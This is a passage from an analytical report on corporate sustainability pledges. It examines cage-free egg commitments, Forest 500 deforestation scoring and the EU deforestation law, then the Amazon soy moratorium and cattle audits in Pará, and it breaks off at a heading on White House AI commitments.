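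Target has a narrower argument about affordability. In some states, low-income mothers can't buy cage-free eggs with benefits from WIC, a federal food programme for women, infants and children. Target and Ahold Delhaize make their new goals conditional on these rules. *Why Target should be pressed about cage-free eggs*, an opinion piece in the Minnesota Star Tribune, counters that the rules affect less than half of one percent of consumers. The obstacle is also shrinking, partly because Target supported rule changes in Minnesota and New York.

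Target had a specific supply problem because bird flu struck the two largest facilities producing cage-free eggs for its own brand. Other companies' claims about supply are weaker. US Foods and Chick-fil-A also blamed bird flu, but neither had made much progress before it arrived, according to Bollard and Buckland. Nearly all the large egg producers in the survey described earlier expected either no cage-free shortage or a brief one. Kroger itself wrote in 2022 that cage-free supply "continues to outpace customer demand". Vox adds that the disease hit caged farms harder at some times and cage-free farms harder at others. An outbreak could explain a delay of some months, but it is a poor explanation for a delay of seven years.

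### The companies' case in Asia

Outside North America and Europe, the supply argument is much stronger. *Global Cage-Free Markets* (Caputo and Sun, 2026) sets out the hotels' side, based partly on confidential interviews. China produces about 40% of the world's eggs, but only about 10% of those are cage-free. The country has no law against cages and doesn't require labels that show how hens were kept. Hotels also use a lot of liquid egg, which is harder to buy cage-free than eggs in the shell.

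Interviewees said that cage-free eggs cost 80% to 300% more than ordinary ones in developing markets, and that many hotels struggle to absorb an increase above roughly 50%. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation*, a summary of the study, gives the premium as 20% to 35% in the United States and 10% in Europe. Head offices also have limited control over franchised hotels, which they don't run themselves. In several markets, the cage-free share at these hotels is 20 to 50 percentage points lower than at company-managed hotels.

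A hotel industry body commissioned the study, and the interviews covered only 12 people at seven hotel groups, plus three animal welfare organisations. Those organisations gave a different account, saying that many hotel groups made their promises between 2016 and 2018 but started serious work only in the past year or two, and that local hotels often didn't know about them. They also said that China's largest egg producer had opened cage-free facilities that can supply the whole country.

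Results at rival companies partly support the animal groups. Hilton reports that its managed hotels are fully cage-free in the Philippines and more than 95% cage-free in Malaysia and Thailand. In Greater China, cage-free eggs make up more than half of egg spending at Marriott's managed hotels, while IHG counts none of its hotels there as aligned. That comparison is unfair to IHG if IHG counts only hotels that have switched completely, but Marriott's figure shows that a large hotel company can buy cage-free eggs in quantity in China.

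Chinese egg producers have their own reasons for waiting to go cage-free. In *From cages to cage-free*, Yang, Langford and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 large producers, who all considered land and money essential for a successful switch. The researchers concluded that the most important short-term steps were to engage corporate buyers and set up trusted certification. In a 2020 survey reported in The Poultry Site's *Chinese cage-free egg industry in early stages but advancing with standardization*, nearly 70% of respondents on the buying side of the market named the lack of standards and labels as the main challenge.

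Producers are therefore waiting for buyers, who say there aren't enough producers. A credible pledge could end this stalemate by assuring farmers that they will have customers. Hotels have rarely offered the long-term contracts that would make their pledges credible, according to Caputo and Sun, so hotels are partly responsible for the shortage they cite.

But some promises were unrealistic from the start. ChickenWatch lists 36 companies with 2025 pledges that cover Morocco, which has no reported cage-free egg production. A company that sets one date for the whole world will probably break its promise somewhere.

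### Credits for eggs bought elsewhere

Companies that can't buy cage-free eggs in some places can claim to have kept their pledges by buying credits for cage-free production elsewhere, as Lagardère did for its shops in Asia. Animal groups favor this more than companies do. The groups that Caputo and Sun interviewed accept credits as a temporary measure for places such as remote resorts, and argue that most companies could meet their commitments by combining credits with direct purchases of cage-free eggs.

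The hotel companies worried about their reputations, and about whether credits replace caged production or just add cage-free eggs to it. Buying credits in Europe, where cage-free eggs are already common, does nothing to build supply in Asia, and few credits are available in countries with very few cage-free farms. Animal groups say that a mix of cage-free eggs and credits has worked well in southern India, but nobody publishes official figures on how many credits companies use there.

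A pledge to *source* only cage-free eggs is a promise about what the company will buy. A tracker that counts credits towards such a pledge without saying so changes what the company promised. It can avoid this by recording egg purchases and credits separately.

### Delays to state laws

Companies take credit for some changes that state laws required. More than 600 of Target's roughly 2,000 stores sell only cage-free eggs, "largely because of state laws", according to Humane World for Animals' *Target renews, strengthens plan to sell only eggs from cage-free hens*. The group led campaigns for those laws, so it has an interest in crediting them, but Target can't legally sell caged eggs in states with such laws.

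Governments have retreated too. In 2025, amid high egg prices, Nevada's governor delayed a coming ban on caged eggs by 120 days, and Arizona's governor delayed her state's ban by seven years. The US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, urged Congress to override every state ban on the sale of caged eggs. The European Commission missed its own 2023 deadline for proposing an end to cages. Still, no state has repealed a cage-free law, according to The Humane League. A company can back out of a pledge by editing a web page, without the public action a governor has to take to delay a law.

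### What followed exposure

Ahold Delhaize faced the largest campaign. Over about a year, activists held hundreds of protests, released nearly a dozen undercover investigations and ran Super Bowl advertisements in New England. In March 2026 the company agreed to publish milestones, report every year and put signs beside its cage-free eggs. The milestones and reports will let campaigners track its progress, but the company kept its 2032 deadline. Under its plan, the cage-free share of unit sales would have to rise 30 percentage points between 2030 and 2032, compared with a 4-point rise in 2025.

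According to *Finally some good news*, a post celebrating the agreement, other companies had been watching to see whether they would have to follow. McInnis (2026), writing for the campaign group Animal Equality, reported that Target renewed its pledge the next month. Target had faced its own campaign, including a petition with more than 195,000 signatures, so its decision can't be attributed to Ahold Delhaize's example alone. The company had no new deadline when activists delivered the petition in July 2025, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune (2025), but nine months later it had a goal for every year to 2030.

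Kroger has not changed its position. Animal Equality's *Kroger chose cages. Now it's facing a global reckoning* (2026) describes a new campaign against the company, including protests at its Cincinnati headquarters, where police arrested an activist. The group estimates that Kroger's lower target leaves up to 12 million hens a year in cages. It says it will continue the campaign until Kroger agrees to meet and sets out a way to end its use of cages.

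Exposing a broken pledge sometimes achieves nothing. In 2010 the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's promised higher welfare standards for all its own-brand fresh chicken within five years, which won it favourable press coverage and an award from CIWF. Eight years later, less than 20% of the chicken it sold met a higher standard, and the company abandoned the promise. Campaigners tried to shame it and newspapers criticised it, but the campaign died down without a new pledge.

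## Deforestation pledges scored from what companies publish

In 2010, the Consumer Goods Forum set its members a target of zero net deforestation by 2020. The forum is an industry network of about 400 manufacturers, retailers and related organisations. Because the target was net, a company could offset clearing in one place by restoring forest in another.

Seven years later the forum still could not tell which companies were on course. Its director of sustainability, Ignacio Gavilan, conceded in Forest Trends' *Supply Change* (2017) that "there's no agreed-upon assessment methodology to measure it". CDP, a charity that collects environmental data from companies, concluded in 2019 that the forum would miss the target. CDP also found that no company could trace all of its palm oil, soy or cattle back to the source, Supply Chain Dive reported. Nestlé admitted that it too would miss the target,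 according to Just Food.

In September 2020 a forum official told FoodNavigator that members had made progress but fallen short. Some members launched a new coalition that month, with a roadmap for each commodity. Taylor (2020) reported that environmental groups were sceptical because the earlier effort had failed. Nobody could calculate a fulfilment rate for the 2020 target because there was no agreed measure.

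### Dormant pledges

By December 2016, Forest Trends, a non-profit organisation, had recorded 760 deforestation pledges by 447 companies, covering palm oil, soy, cattle, and timber and pulp. It called a pledge dormant if the company had never reported progress towards the goal or a milestone and the deadline had passed. If a pledge had no deadline, it was dormant if the company had announced it in 2015 or earlier and never reported progress. By this definition, 151 pledges (20%) were dormant, and 135 companies had at least one.

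The 20% figure for dormant pledges is probably too low. The total included pledges that were not yet due, which could not be classed as dormant. A pledge also could never be classed as dormant once the company had published a single figure for it, even a starting baseline, so a pledge reported on once in 2013 and never again would not be counted.

A dormant pledge is not necessarily broken. Forest Trends suggests that the company may have merged with another, lacked staff, struggled to find a suitable measure, changed its priorities or never meant to keep the promise. A company's progress report also does not establish whether it has kept its pledge. Walmart reported 100% progress on a zero-deforestation pledge for cattle when, as Forest Trends noted, there was no universal system for measuring such pledges.

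### How Forest 500 produces a score

Global Canopy, a charity in Oxford, has run the Forest 500 assessment since 2014. It assesses "powerbrokers", companies that produce or buy enough of a commodity to have a large influence on deforestation, whether or not they have made a pledge. The nine commodities are beef, leather, soy, palm oil, timber, pulp and paper, cocoa, coffee and rubber. Deleting a pledge doesn't remove a company from the assessment, whereas it can remove one from a register of pledges.

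Assessors then read only what each company has published on its own website or through public reporting portals, so a newspaper investigation can't lower a score. In 2025 they did this between 19 May and 17 November. Under Global Canopy's *Company Assessment Methodology 2023* (2023), companies could see their results before publication and object, but only by citing documents that were already public during the assessment period.

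The assessors answer a fixed set of questions for each commodity. Some are about the strength of the company's promise, and small differences in wording can change the score. On one such question in 2023, a company-wide promise to stop all conversion of natural ecosystems, which include savannahs and wetlands as well as forests, scored 3 points. A promise to end deforestation scored 1.5, and the Consumer Goods Forum's promise of zero net deforestation scored 0.5. A promise limited to one region scored 0.

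Other questions cover whether the company acts on its promise by tracing its purchases, monitoring its suppliers, publishing the deforestation-free share of its volume and having that figure verified. For retailers, the questions apply only to own-brand products. The total score is an average across commodities, with powerbroker commodities counted twice. A company that scores 60% for its powerbroker commodity and 30% for another would average 50%.

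A company can score well having confirmed that only a small share of its supply is free of deforestation. Global Canopy's *Companies profit, forests fall* (2025) gave Michelin, the French tyre maker, the highest score for rubber, 65%. Michelin earned this with a risk-mapping tool used by 80% of its suppliers, a system for tracing and monitoring them, and plans for bringing them into compliance. But it reported that only 9% of its natural rubber was free of deforestation and conversion, and it had not confirmed whether the other 91%, more than 770,000 tonnes a year, came from cleared land.

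Scoring promises separately from their implementation stops a company from getting a good total score for promises alone. The fashion chain H&M raised its commitment score from 66% to 93% in a year, partly by signing a stricter pledge on leather. In the next assessment, its total score was 38%.

### The results published in 2025 and 2026

The April 2026 Forest 500 report covers the 2025 assessment. It classed 19 companies (4%) as leaders, with pledges for all their commodities and much stronger implementation than most. Another 313 (63%) had partial pledges, weak implementation or both, and 168 (33%) were "laggards" with no deforestation pledge at all. The previous edition had 16 leaders, 316 companies in the middle group and 168 laggards.

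The rise from 16 to 19 leaders is weak evidence of progress. Seven companies joined the group and four left, three of them because Global Canopy had added questions about how producers and processors monitor their suppliers. Companies can also be leaders with low scores. Three of the new leaders scored between 41% and 44%, less than the palm oil company Wilmar, which is in the middle group with 46%. One of the three, the Indonesian palm oil company PT Citra Borneo Indah, became a leader even though a Global Canopy footnote links it to cases of non-compliance.

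The companies in the laggard group also changed, although their number did not. Nine companies joined the group by weakening or dropping their pledges, and changes to the list of companies added a few more, so about ten laggards must have published a deforestation pledge. Twenty-four companies have not published one since the assessment began in 2014, including Land O'Lakes, the American cooperative that removed its cage-free pledge.

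The share of companies with pledges for all their commodities rose from 27% to 29%. It had been 33% in 2023, when the assessment covered 350 companies and six commodities. Global Canopy then added 150 companies along with cocoa, coffee and rubber, and attributes the fall to the new commodities. Companies with pledges for all their commodities on the old list could fall short on the new one even if their pledges hadn't changed.

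Global Canopy counted 14 companies that backtracked in 2025, including Subway, which had gone silent about its eggs. Nike committed in 2024 to protect priority forests and buy certified packaging, then removed pulp and paper from its sustainability reporting in 2025. It did not respond when Mongabay, an environmental news site, asked why.

Two other cases are less clear. Global Canopy listed the Brazilian meatpacker Minerva because it had changed the wording of a CDP filing to cover only illegal deforestation, which is a narrower commitment because Brazilian law allows some clearing. Minerva replied that its public target, set in 2021, had always covered only illegal deforestation. Both accounts can be true if the broader wording appeared only in the filing. Thang Loi, a Vietnamese coffee company, is on the list because its certification lapsed in 2022 and its public documents show no sign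 of a renewal. Global Canopy inferred the retreat from this lack of published evidence and counted it three years after the lapse.

The largest group of deadlines fell in 2025. In the earlier edition, 49% of the companies had promised to remove deforestation from at least one supply chain by that year, and Global Canopy expected "only a handful" to succeed. Its 2026 report states that companies have now missed these targets. This is probably true of most of them, since only 24% of companies reported that more than half their volume of at least one commodity was free of deforestation and conversion. But the assessors stopped reading company publications on 17 November 2025, and some deadlines, such as Hershey's, ran to 31 December. Global Canopy does not report what share of companies met their 2025 targets, and it collected its data too early to calculate this.

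### What a disclosure score can and cannot show

A disclosure score shows whether a company has made a specific public promise and how much evidence it offers. It can also reveal gaps that are not visible in the company's own summary. Nestlé, which scored 71%, says 96.7% of its main supply chains for seven commodities were deforestation-free at the end of 2025. The Forest 500 assessors looked at each commodity separately, at a somewhat earlier date, and recorded at least 80% for five of them but only 46% for cocoa.

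The score doesn't measure whether anyone cleared forest. Global Canopy's *How to interpret Forest 500 scores* (2024) warns that a high score is no guarantee against deforestation on the ground. A company can publish good documents and still buy from cleared land, as the case of PT Citra Borneo Indah suggests. Verification helps, but in the 2024 assessment only 19% of companies had verified more than half their volume of any commodity. Its value also depends on who does it. Hershey reported that all its cocoa was certified as deforestation-free, and Global Canopy replied that it did not consider all the certification schemes credible. Testing whether companies with high scores cause less clearing would require evidence from outside the companies, such as the satellite images and sales records that exist for Brazilian soy and cattle.

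Whether assessors should treat silence as failure is a harder question. The best argument for doing so is that the company can produce the evidence with far less effort than anyone else. It knows its suppliers, or could ask them, while an outsider may spend months tracing one shipment. A silent company that is complying can improve its score by publishing what it knows. If assessors left silent companies out instead, a company with bad figures would do best to hide them. Global Canopy also gives some credit for disclosing bad results. In 2023, for example, a producer could earn 2 points for reporting how many of its sites had broken its own deforestation commitment.

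However, companies stay silent for many reasons, and the rule treats them all alike. Disney and Mars did not publish their progress on cage-free eggs until a journalist asked. The companies with 0% in Forest 500 include the Nehe Shenglei Soybean Plantation Farmer Specialty Cooperative. A farmers' cooperative may have no one who writes sustainability policies, and it would score 0% even if its members had cleared no land for decades. A multinational with a reporting department can raise its score without changing what it buys.

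Scoring silence as failure is fair if the score is a grade for openness, but misleading if readers take it as a grade for conduct. Mongabay, covering the 2025 edition, wrote that only 3% of major companies were taking action to stop forest destruction. Further down in the same article, it explained that the assessment primarily measured transparency and that companies might be doing things they had not disclosed. The data supported a narrower claim, that 3% had published evidence of adequate action for all their commodities. A tracker can prevent some of this confusion by listing "no information" separately from "reported failure", much as Forest Trends did with dormant pledges.

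### Did the coming EU law prompt action?

The EU Deforestation Regulation will require companies that sell these commodities in the European Union, or export them from it, to trace them to where they were produced. They will also have to show that the goods are legal and that nobody cleared forest for them after 2020. Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains* (2026) argues that the law changed companies' behaviour before it applied. Of the 68 companies whose public documents cited the law, 45 mentioned it in connection with traceability. The share of companies that disclosed no traceability system fell from 58% to 53%.

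Some of the citations are good evidence of motive. The Brazilian meatpacker FriGol wrote that it had joined a cattle-tracing programme to stay ahead of requirements such as the EU's. Others show only an intention. Domino's Pizza aimed to make its European business compliant by the end of 2025, but did not answer when Mongabay asked whether it had. Global Canopy suspects that many more companies acted in private, but an assessment based on public documents can't confirm this.

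The changes by commodity are small and uneven. Each percentage in the table is a share of the companies Forest 500 assessed for that commodity.

| Commodity | Have a zero-deforestation pledge, 2025 | Disclose a traceability system, 2024 and 2025 | Report over half their volume as free of deforestation and conversion, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 39% | 30%, 30% | 8%, 7% |
| Cocoa | 56% | 26%, 29% | 8%, 9% |
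| Coffee | 47% | 14%, 18% | 7%, 5% |
| Leather | 29% | 29%, 33% | 1%, 1% |
| Palm oil | 76% | 49%, 50% | 41%, 40% |
| Pulp and paper | 54% | 20%, 25% | 12%, 13% |
| Rubber | 41% | 23%, 24% | 0%, 0% |
| Soy | 48% | 23%, 26% | 6%, 7% |
| Timber | 75% | 33%, 39% | 7%, 14% |

Disclosed traceability rose for eight of the nine commodities, which fits Global Canopy's explanation. It did not rise for beef, although the law covers beef too. Because the law covers all nine, there is no uncovered commodity to compare them with. The share of companies reporting mostly deforestation-free volumes rose clearly only for timber, which was already subject to an older EU law. A company may also have had a tracing system for years and described it publicly only when European customers began to ask. Global Canopy calls the changes "newly reported", which is accurate whether or not the actions themselves were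 new.

Palm oil shows that pressure other than law can work. Companies that deal in it have the most pledges and the most traceability. In *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action*, Rollscane (2026) attributes this to two decades of campaigns and pressure from customers and investors. Older evidence also points to regulation. In 2017 Forest Trends found pledges at 21 of 23 paper and pulp companies but only 28 of 54 farming companies, and suggested that timber trade rules might be part of the reason.

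The law probably prompted some companies to trace their supplies, or at least to say that they did, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the overall rise it caused. A better test would compare companies that sell a lot in the EU with similar ones that sell little there, before and after the law became likely. During most of the 2025 assessment, companies could still expect the law to apply at the end of that year, so a slowdown in new disclosures after the postponement to 2026 would be further evidence that the deadline had been driving them. Global Canopy wants the law to go ahead without further changes, so a test by someone else would be more convincing.

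The EU deforestation law was due to apply from the end of 2024 but still did not apply in early December 2026. *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test* (Mercer, 2026) gives the start date as 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for most smaller ones. In September, *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (Condon, 2026) reported that a briefing for Australian exporters appeared to have removed any doubt that the launch would go ahead. Breaking the law can cost a company 4% or more of its EU turnover. Once the law applies, it will require much of what these companies had promised voluntarily for goods sold in the EU, but their pledges about goods sold elsewhere will remain voluntary.

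## Amazon soy and cattle: pledges checked against satellite images and sales records

In 2006, a Greenpeace campaign and the threat of boycotts led Brazil's main soy traders to promise to stop buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. Outsiders could check this promise, called the Amazon Soy Moratorium, against satellite images, which no trader controls. The traders largely kept it for almost 20 years, but most of them withdrew in early 2026. Slaughterhouses began signing similar agreements about cattle in 2009, but the checks on those agreements have a large gap.

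### One rule for every trader

Under the moratorium, traders would not buy or finance soy from Amazon land deforested after July 2008, the cut-off date in the pact's final form. Brazilian law is less strict. A farmer in the Amazon must preserve 80% of the land but may clear the rest (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). The pact also excluded soy from land cleared legally after the cut-off date.

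Monitors used satellite images to find soy growing on land that had lost its forest since the cut-off date, then matched each field to a property. The traders stopped buying from the whole property, because otherwise a farmer could have sold soy from a new field as soy from an old one. Third-party auditors then checked the traders.

Traders and campaign groups, including Greenpeace Brazil and WWF-Brazil, were members of the Soy Working Group. The environment ministry and Banco do Brasil, a state-controlled bank, supported the pact, according to Global Canopy's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2025). Both sides had agreed in advance on the rule and the monitoring, whereas with cage-free eggs, campaigners keep the count and companies can dispute it afterwards.

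In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) attribute the high compliance largely to the uniform rule and the shared monitoring, which meant no trader had to build its own tracing system. The signatories also bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy, so a blocked farmer had few other customers. A trader that had bought from a blocked farm could not make up for it with better reporting, whereas a company can raise its Forest 500 score by publishing more.

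### What happened to the forest

When the pact began, nearly a third of the growth in the Amazon's soy area came from clearing forest directly for soy. After the traders put the pact into practice, such clearing fell to almost zero, according to Rausch and colleagues. The soy area still more than tripled, because farmers could expand onto 9.7 to 15 million hectares cleared before the cut-off. Most of the new soy went onto old farmland, but DW's *Brazil's soy giants clear way for deforestation* (2026) presents the tripling as evidence that forest clearing for soy had increased.

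The near-zero figure shows that farmers followed the rule, but it doesn't show whether more forest survived. A rancher could sell old pasture to a soy farmer and clear forest for new pasture elsewhere without this counting as a violation. A better measure is total deforestation in the places where soy was likely to expand. Rausch and colleagues estimate that the pact reduced deforestation in those places by 35%, or 1.8 million hectares, over its first ten years. This estimate includes forest outside soy farms, so the pact seems to have reduced clearing on other land within the Amazon rather than pushing it there.

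The government was also improving its own forest policies in those years, so a before-and-after comparison would count the effects of those policies as effects of the pact. The fall of around 70% in monitored areas that DW reports, a figure from the Brazilian research institute IPAM, may have this problem. The 35% is an estimate relative to what would probably have happened without the pact. Researchers can separate the two influences because law enforcement should slow clearing on every kind of land, while the pact should matter most where soy can grow. An extra fall on soy-suitable land therefore suggests the pact had an effect. Researchers can't separate the influences perfectly, though, because the pact and public policy reinforce each other, according to Rausch and colleagues.

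Some of the pressure to clear land may also have moved to other regions, especially the Cerrado, the savannah that borders the Amazon. The moratorium did not cover the Cerrado, so traders could buy soy from newly cleared land there without breaking their pledge. Rausch and colleagues accept the evidence for this shift but still call the moratorium the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy anywhere.

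Repórter Brasil (2026) describes a study by the Brazilian Institute for Competition and Innovation that concluded the moratorium had not reduced Amazon deforestation. An agribusiness group used the study in court against the moratorium, but specialists whom the reporters consulted found flaws in its method. The work by Rausch and colleagues also has ties to one side of the dispute, since WWF-Switzerland funded it and WWF-Brazil supported the moratorium in court. But the team published its data and code, so critics can rerun the analysis.

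### The cattle agreements and their audits

The cattle agreements began with lawsuits over deforestation for ranching in the state of Pará. According to Greenpeace, federal prosecutors and Brazil's environment agency sued people and companies, and the slaughterhouses then signed settlements with the prosecutors. The settlements are more than voluntary pledges because prosecutors can take a signatory to court for breaking one. They are also narrower than the soy pact because they allow cattle from legally cleared land. They prohibit buying cattle from land cleared illegally since August 2008, from protected areas or invaded indigenous land, and from employers on the government's slave labour list.

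Each slaughterhouse monitors its own suppliers and hires an auditor to check a sample of its purchases. The prosecution service (MPF) then publishes the results by company. The table gives the figures for Pará from the MPF's *3º Ciclo Unificado de Auditorias do TAC da Carne na Amazônia* (2026), which it presented in August.

| Year of audit | Irregular share, all audited companies | Irregular share, JBS | Highest share the prosecutors called satisfactory | Audited companies' share of the state's cattle trade |
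|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10.4% | 19.1% | 30% | 73% |
| 2019 | 6.2% | 8.3% | 20% | 65% |
| 2020 | 10.0% | 32.0% | 9.95% | 69% |
| 2022 | 6.0% | 16.7% | 7% | 67% |
| 2023 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 5% | 77% |
| 2025 | 8.2% | 3.0% | 5% | 79% |
| 2026 | 5.4% | 2.3% | 4% | 89% |

JBS, the Brazilian meat company, repeatedly disputed its audit results. After the first audit, its sustainability director blamed vague criteria, inconsistent public databases and an auditor that took a cautious view of doubtful cases, O Eco reported. But only 0.1% of purchases by its competitor Minerva showed signs of irregularity in the same audit. In the 2020 audit, prosecutors judged 300,913 of the 940,617 cattle JBS had traded to be irregular, according to IHU (2021). JBS replied that the true rate was much lower.

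The dispute over the next audit is easier to judge because MPF's *Apresentação dos Resultados do 4º Ciclo de Auditorias do TAC da Pecuária* (2022) includes both JBS's objection and the prosecutors' answer. The auditors had used a government satellite dataset labelled 2008. JBS argued that this dataset should contain no clearing after 1 August 2008, that earlier audits had not used it, and that nobody had formally told the company it included later clearing. The prosecutors answered that the agreement covers all illegal clearing after July 2008, whatever the label on the data. When they recalculated the rate without the disputed dataset, it fell from 16.73% to 8.85%, still above the 7% they considered satisfactory.

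JBS's rate has since fallen to 2.3%. Two smaller companies, Frigol and Masterboi, went from 17% and 31% in the first audit to zero by the fourth. The audits show that a slaughterhouse in Pará can bring its direct purchases into compliance within a few years. They can't show whether publicity, the threat of legal action or pressure from customers caused the improvement.

The overall rate is less informative because companies move in and out of the audited group. Two of the worst performers in 2025, Frigorífico Aliança with 66.5% irregular cattle and Marchantaria Planalto with 45.8%, submitted no audit in 2026. Their absence probably explains part of the fall in the overall rate from 8.2% to 5.4%. Three companies accounted for 88% of the irregular animals in the 2026 sample, and eight of the 14 audited companies had a rate of 0.0%. The standard has also changed. In 2020 the prosecutors set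 the satisfactory level at 9.95%, the average rate in that year's audits.

Only 14 of the 54 companies that prosecutors summoned in Pará completed the 2026 audit, though those 14 handle 89% of the cattle. Of the 11 significant signatories that submitted no audit in 2022, at least six submitted none in 2026 either, even though the agreements are legally binding and prosecutors had said in 2022 that they would enforce them against absent companies.

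For companies without an audit, the prosecutors run an automatic check of cattle movements against public records. In Pará, it flagged 33% of the cattle bought by unaudited signatories and 36% of those bought by companies that had signed nothing. These figures aren't comparable with the 5.4% for audited companies, because auditors can accept a justification for animals that the automatic check would count as irregular. Across all six states in the programme, auditors found signs of irregularity for 64% of the animals they sampled, but they accepted a justification for 57% of the sample and counted only the remaining 7% as irregular.

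So most of the gap could come from the chance to explain. Some explanations are surely good, since public land records contain errors and a rancher may have settled an old violation. But the low rates depend heavily on the judgement of auditors whom the slaughterhouses pay, and the prosecutors' presentation does not break down the accepted justifications. Publishing these justifications by company would let outsiders judge them.

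The results are also published late. The August 2026 presentation covers purchases from January 2023 to December 2024, so an irregular purchase at the start of that period did not appear in the published figures for more than three and a half years.

### Calves from unchecked farms

Cattle are harder to trace than soy, which stays in one field until harvest and can be photographed there by satellite. A calf may be born on one farm, grow up on a second and fatten on a third, but the slaughterhouse checks only the farm that sells it the animal. The earlier farms are called indirect suppliers. A rancher can graze calves on illegally cleared land and sell them to a neighbour with a clean record, who then sells them to JBS, and the slaughterhouse still passes its audit.

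Official movement permits, which record each transfer of cattle between farms, can expose some of these cases. Brasil de Fato examined the permits for a 216-hectare farm with no sign of feedlots. Almost 3,000 cattle left the farm between January 2020 and March 2023, which is more than four a year for every hectare, including land still under native vegetation. The farm may have raised them unusually intensively, but a simpler explanation is that many came from elsewhere. Most of the cattle went to slaughter, about 57% of those to one JBS plant and others to Frigol, the company with a perfect score in recent audits.

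The audits partly test for this with a productivity criterion, which flags farms that sell more cattle than their land could plausibly raise. Breaches of this criterion were the most common problem in the 2026 audits and affected nearly half of all irregular animals across the six states. The criterion catches only crude cases, so a rancher who mixes a modest number of outside calves into a large herd would pass.

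To check every farm, slaughterhouses would need to see permits for transactions they were not part of. In 2022 the prosecutors planned a pilot of an automatic tool for indirect suppliers and a timetable for including them. In November 2025, at the UN climate conference in Brazil, they announced a rule for tracing these suppliers (Para Terra Boa, 2026). The agenda for their August 2026 meeting still included a session explaining the details. Seventeen years after the first agreements, the published rates of irregularity still cover only direct suppliers, so nobody can convert JBS's 2.3% into a share of beef free of illegal deforestation.

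### How the soy pact came apart

In 2024 Mato Grosso, one of Brazil's main soy-growing states, passed a law withdrawing tax incentives from companies in the moratorium. Brazil's Supreme Court first blocked the law, then allowed the tax rule to take effect in January 2026. In August 2025 the antitrust agency, CADE, suspended the pact while it investigated whether the traders had acted as a cartel, and a federal judge in Brasília lifted that suspension a week later. The traders' use of a single rule made the pact easy to check, but it also gave their opponents grounds to allege a cartel. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the pact and in nearby areas outside it, which is evidence against price-fixing.

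On 5 January 2026 the governor of Mato Grosso announced that Abiove, the trade body for soy traders and processors, was leaving the pact together with major traders. Abiove's members include ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Cofco and Louis Dreyfus. Abiove confirmed only that it had begun talks to leave, according to Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026), but it and about two-thirds of the participating companies were already missing from the pact's website.

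Reuters called the tax change a key factor, and Repórter Brasil reported that companies feared losing state incentives worth billions of reais. Abiove gave its own reason in Business and Human Rights Centre's *ABIOVE responded to 'Retreat or respect?' report*, saying the agreement had "fulfilled its historic role". It said it trusted legislation to continue the work, stressed the need for legal certainty and promised that companies would individually meet the demands of export markets.

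Farmers' groups had a more direct complaint, which was that the traders would indefinitely refuse soy from land that farmers had cleared within the legal limit. The complaint has some merit, but few soy farmers stood to lose much. Rausch and colleagues calculate that soy farms in the Amazon have only about 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still legally clear, less than 1% of the soy area there. Those farms also had enough eligible land to expand soy by nearly 20% without clearing anything. The researchers suspect that people hoping to profit from new land on the frontier drove part of the opposition.

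Critics also doubt that the law can replace the moratorium. *Science vs politics* (2026), from the Nature-based Solutions Initiative, summarises modelling by Aline Soterroni in which even strict application of Brazil's main forest law would fail to prevent half of the deforestation projected for farm expansion up to 2050. Landowners can also regularise some violations of that law later, while the moratorium continued to exclude land cleared after July 2008. Rausch and colleagues add that as many as a quarter of soy properties have illegal deforestation, so enforcement would have to improve a great deal.

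The traders left once membership cost them tax benefits, not because they had been caught cheating. Monitoring had shown that they were following the rule, but this gave them no reason to stay, and it could not protect the pact from a state government that objected to the rule itself. Their departure was easy to see because the pact had a single public list of members. A trader that quietly weakened its own policy would have been harder to catch.

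### The position at the end of 2026

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court (STF) upheld both the pact and the state laws that punish companies for joining it. According to the STF's summary, Mato Grosso had argued that its law left companies free to join such agreements and only set conditions for public benefits. The court accepted much the same reasoning. Justice Flávio Dino held that companies may make such agreements and that states need not grant them benefits, according to Macia (2026) in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio”*. *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (Folhapress, 2026) reported that the ruling also ended the antitrust case.

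The traders may therefore return to the moratorium, but at the same cost that led them to leave. Abiove welcomed the recognition of voluntary commitments but spoke of the pact in the past tense. The soy producers' association in Mato Grosso promised to fight any agreement that recreates it. On 30 November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

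Nobody yet knows how much deforestation the pact's end will cause. A preliminary IPAM study, reported by DW, projects that Amazon deforestation will rise by up to 30% by 2045. Rausch and colleagues project 1.4 million hectares of additional clearing over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. They assume that losing the pact will undo roughly what it achieved, so any doubts about the 35% estimate apply to this projection too. Eduardo Vanin, a soy market analyst, told DW that he expects clearing to become easier but predicts no dramatic spike. Amazon deforestation was at its lowest level in a decade when the court ruled in August, according to Sá Pessoa, but the pact had ended only months earlier, too recently for that figure to reveal much about the effect.

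Pressure now comes mainly from foreign buyers. Fourteen large European buyers, including Lidl and Aldi, said they would stop buying soy products unless the supply chain remained fully traceable. Brazilian producers estimate that changes in storage and transport routes under the EU's coming deforestation law will add about $60 a tonne, or 12%, to the price of soy for the EU, according to C-Level Folha's *Regra antidesmatamento europeia pode encarecer em 12% soja brasileira vendida ao bloco* (2026). If traders separate compliant soy for Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, farmers will still be able to sell soy grown on newly cleared land. The EU takes only 19% of the Amazon's soy, and its law accepts soy from land cleared in the 12 years before its cut-off date at the end of 2020, which the moratorium excluded.

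The satellite images are still available, but without the shared system outsiders must trace purchases trader by trader. Journalists already do this in places the pact never covered. *Bunge, Cofco, ADM and CHS traded soybeans with farmer cited for deforestation* (Ojeda, 2026) linked the four companies to a farmer in the north-eastern state of Piauí. The environment agency had found 1,800 hectares of unauthorised clearing on one of his farms before he sold the companies his soy.

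## The White House AI commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

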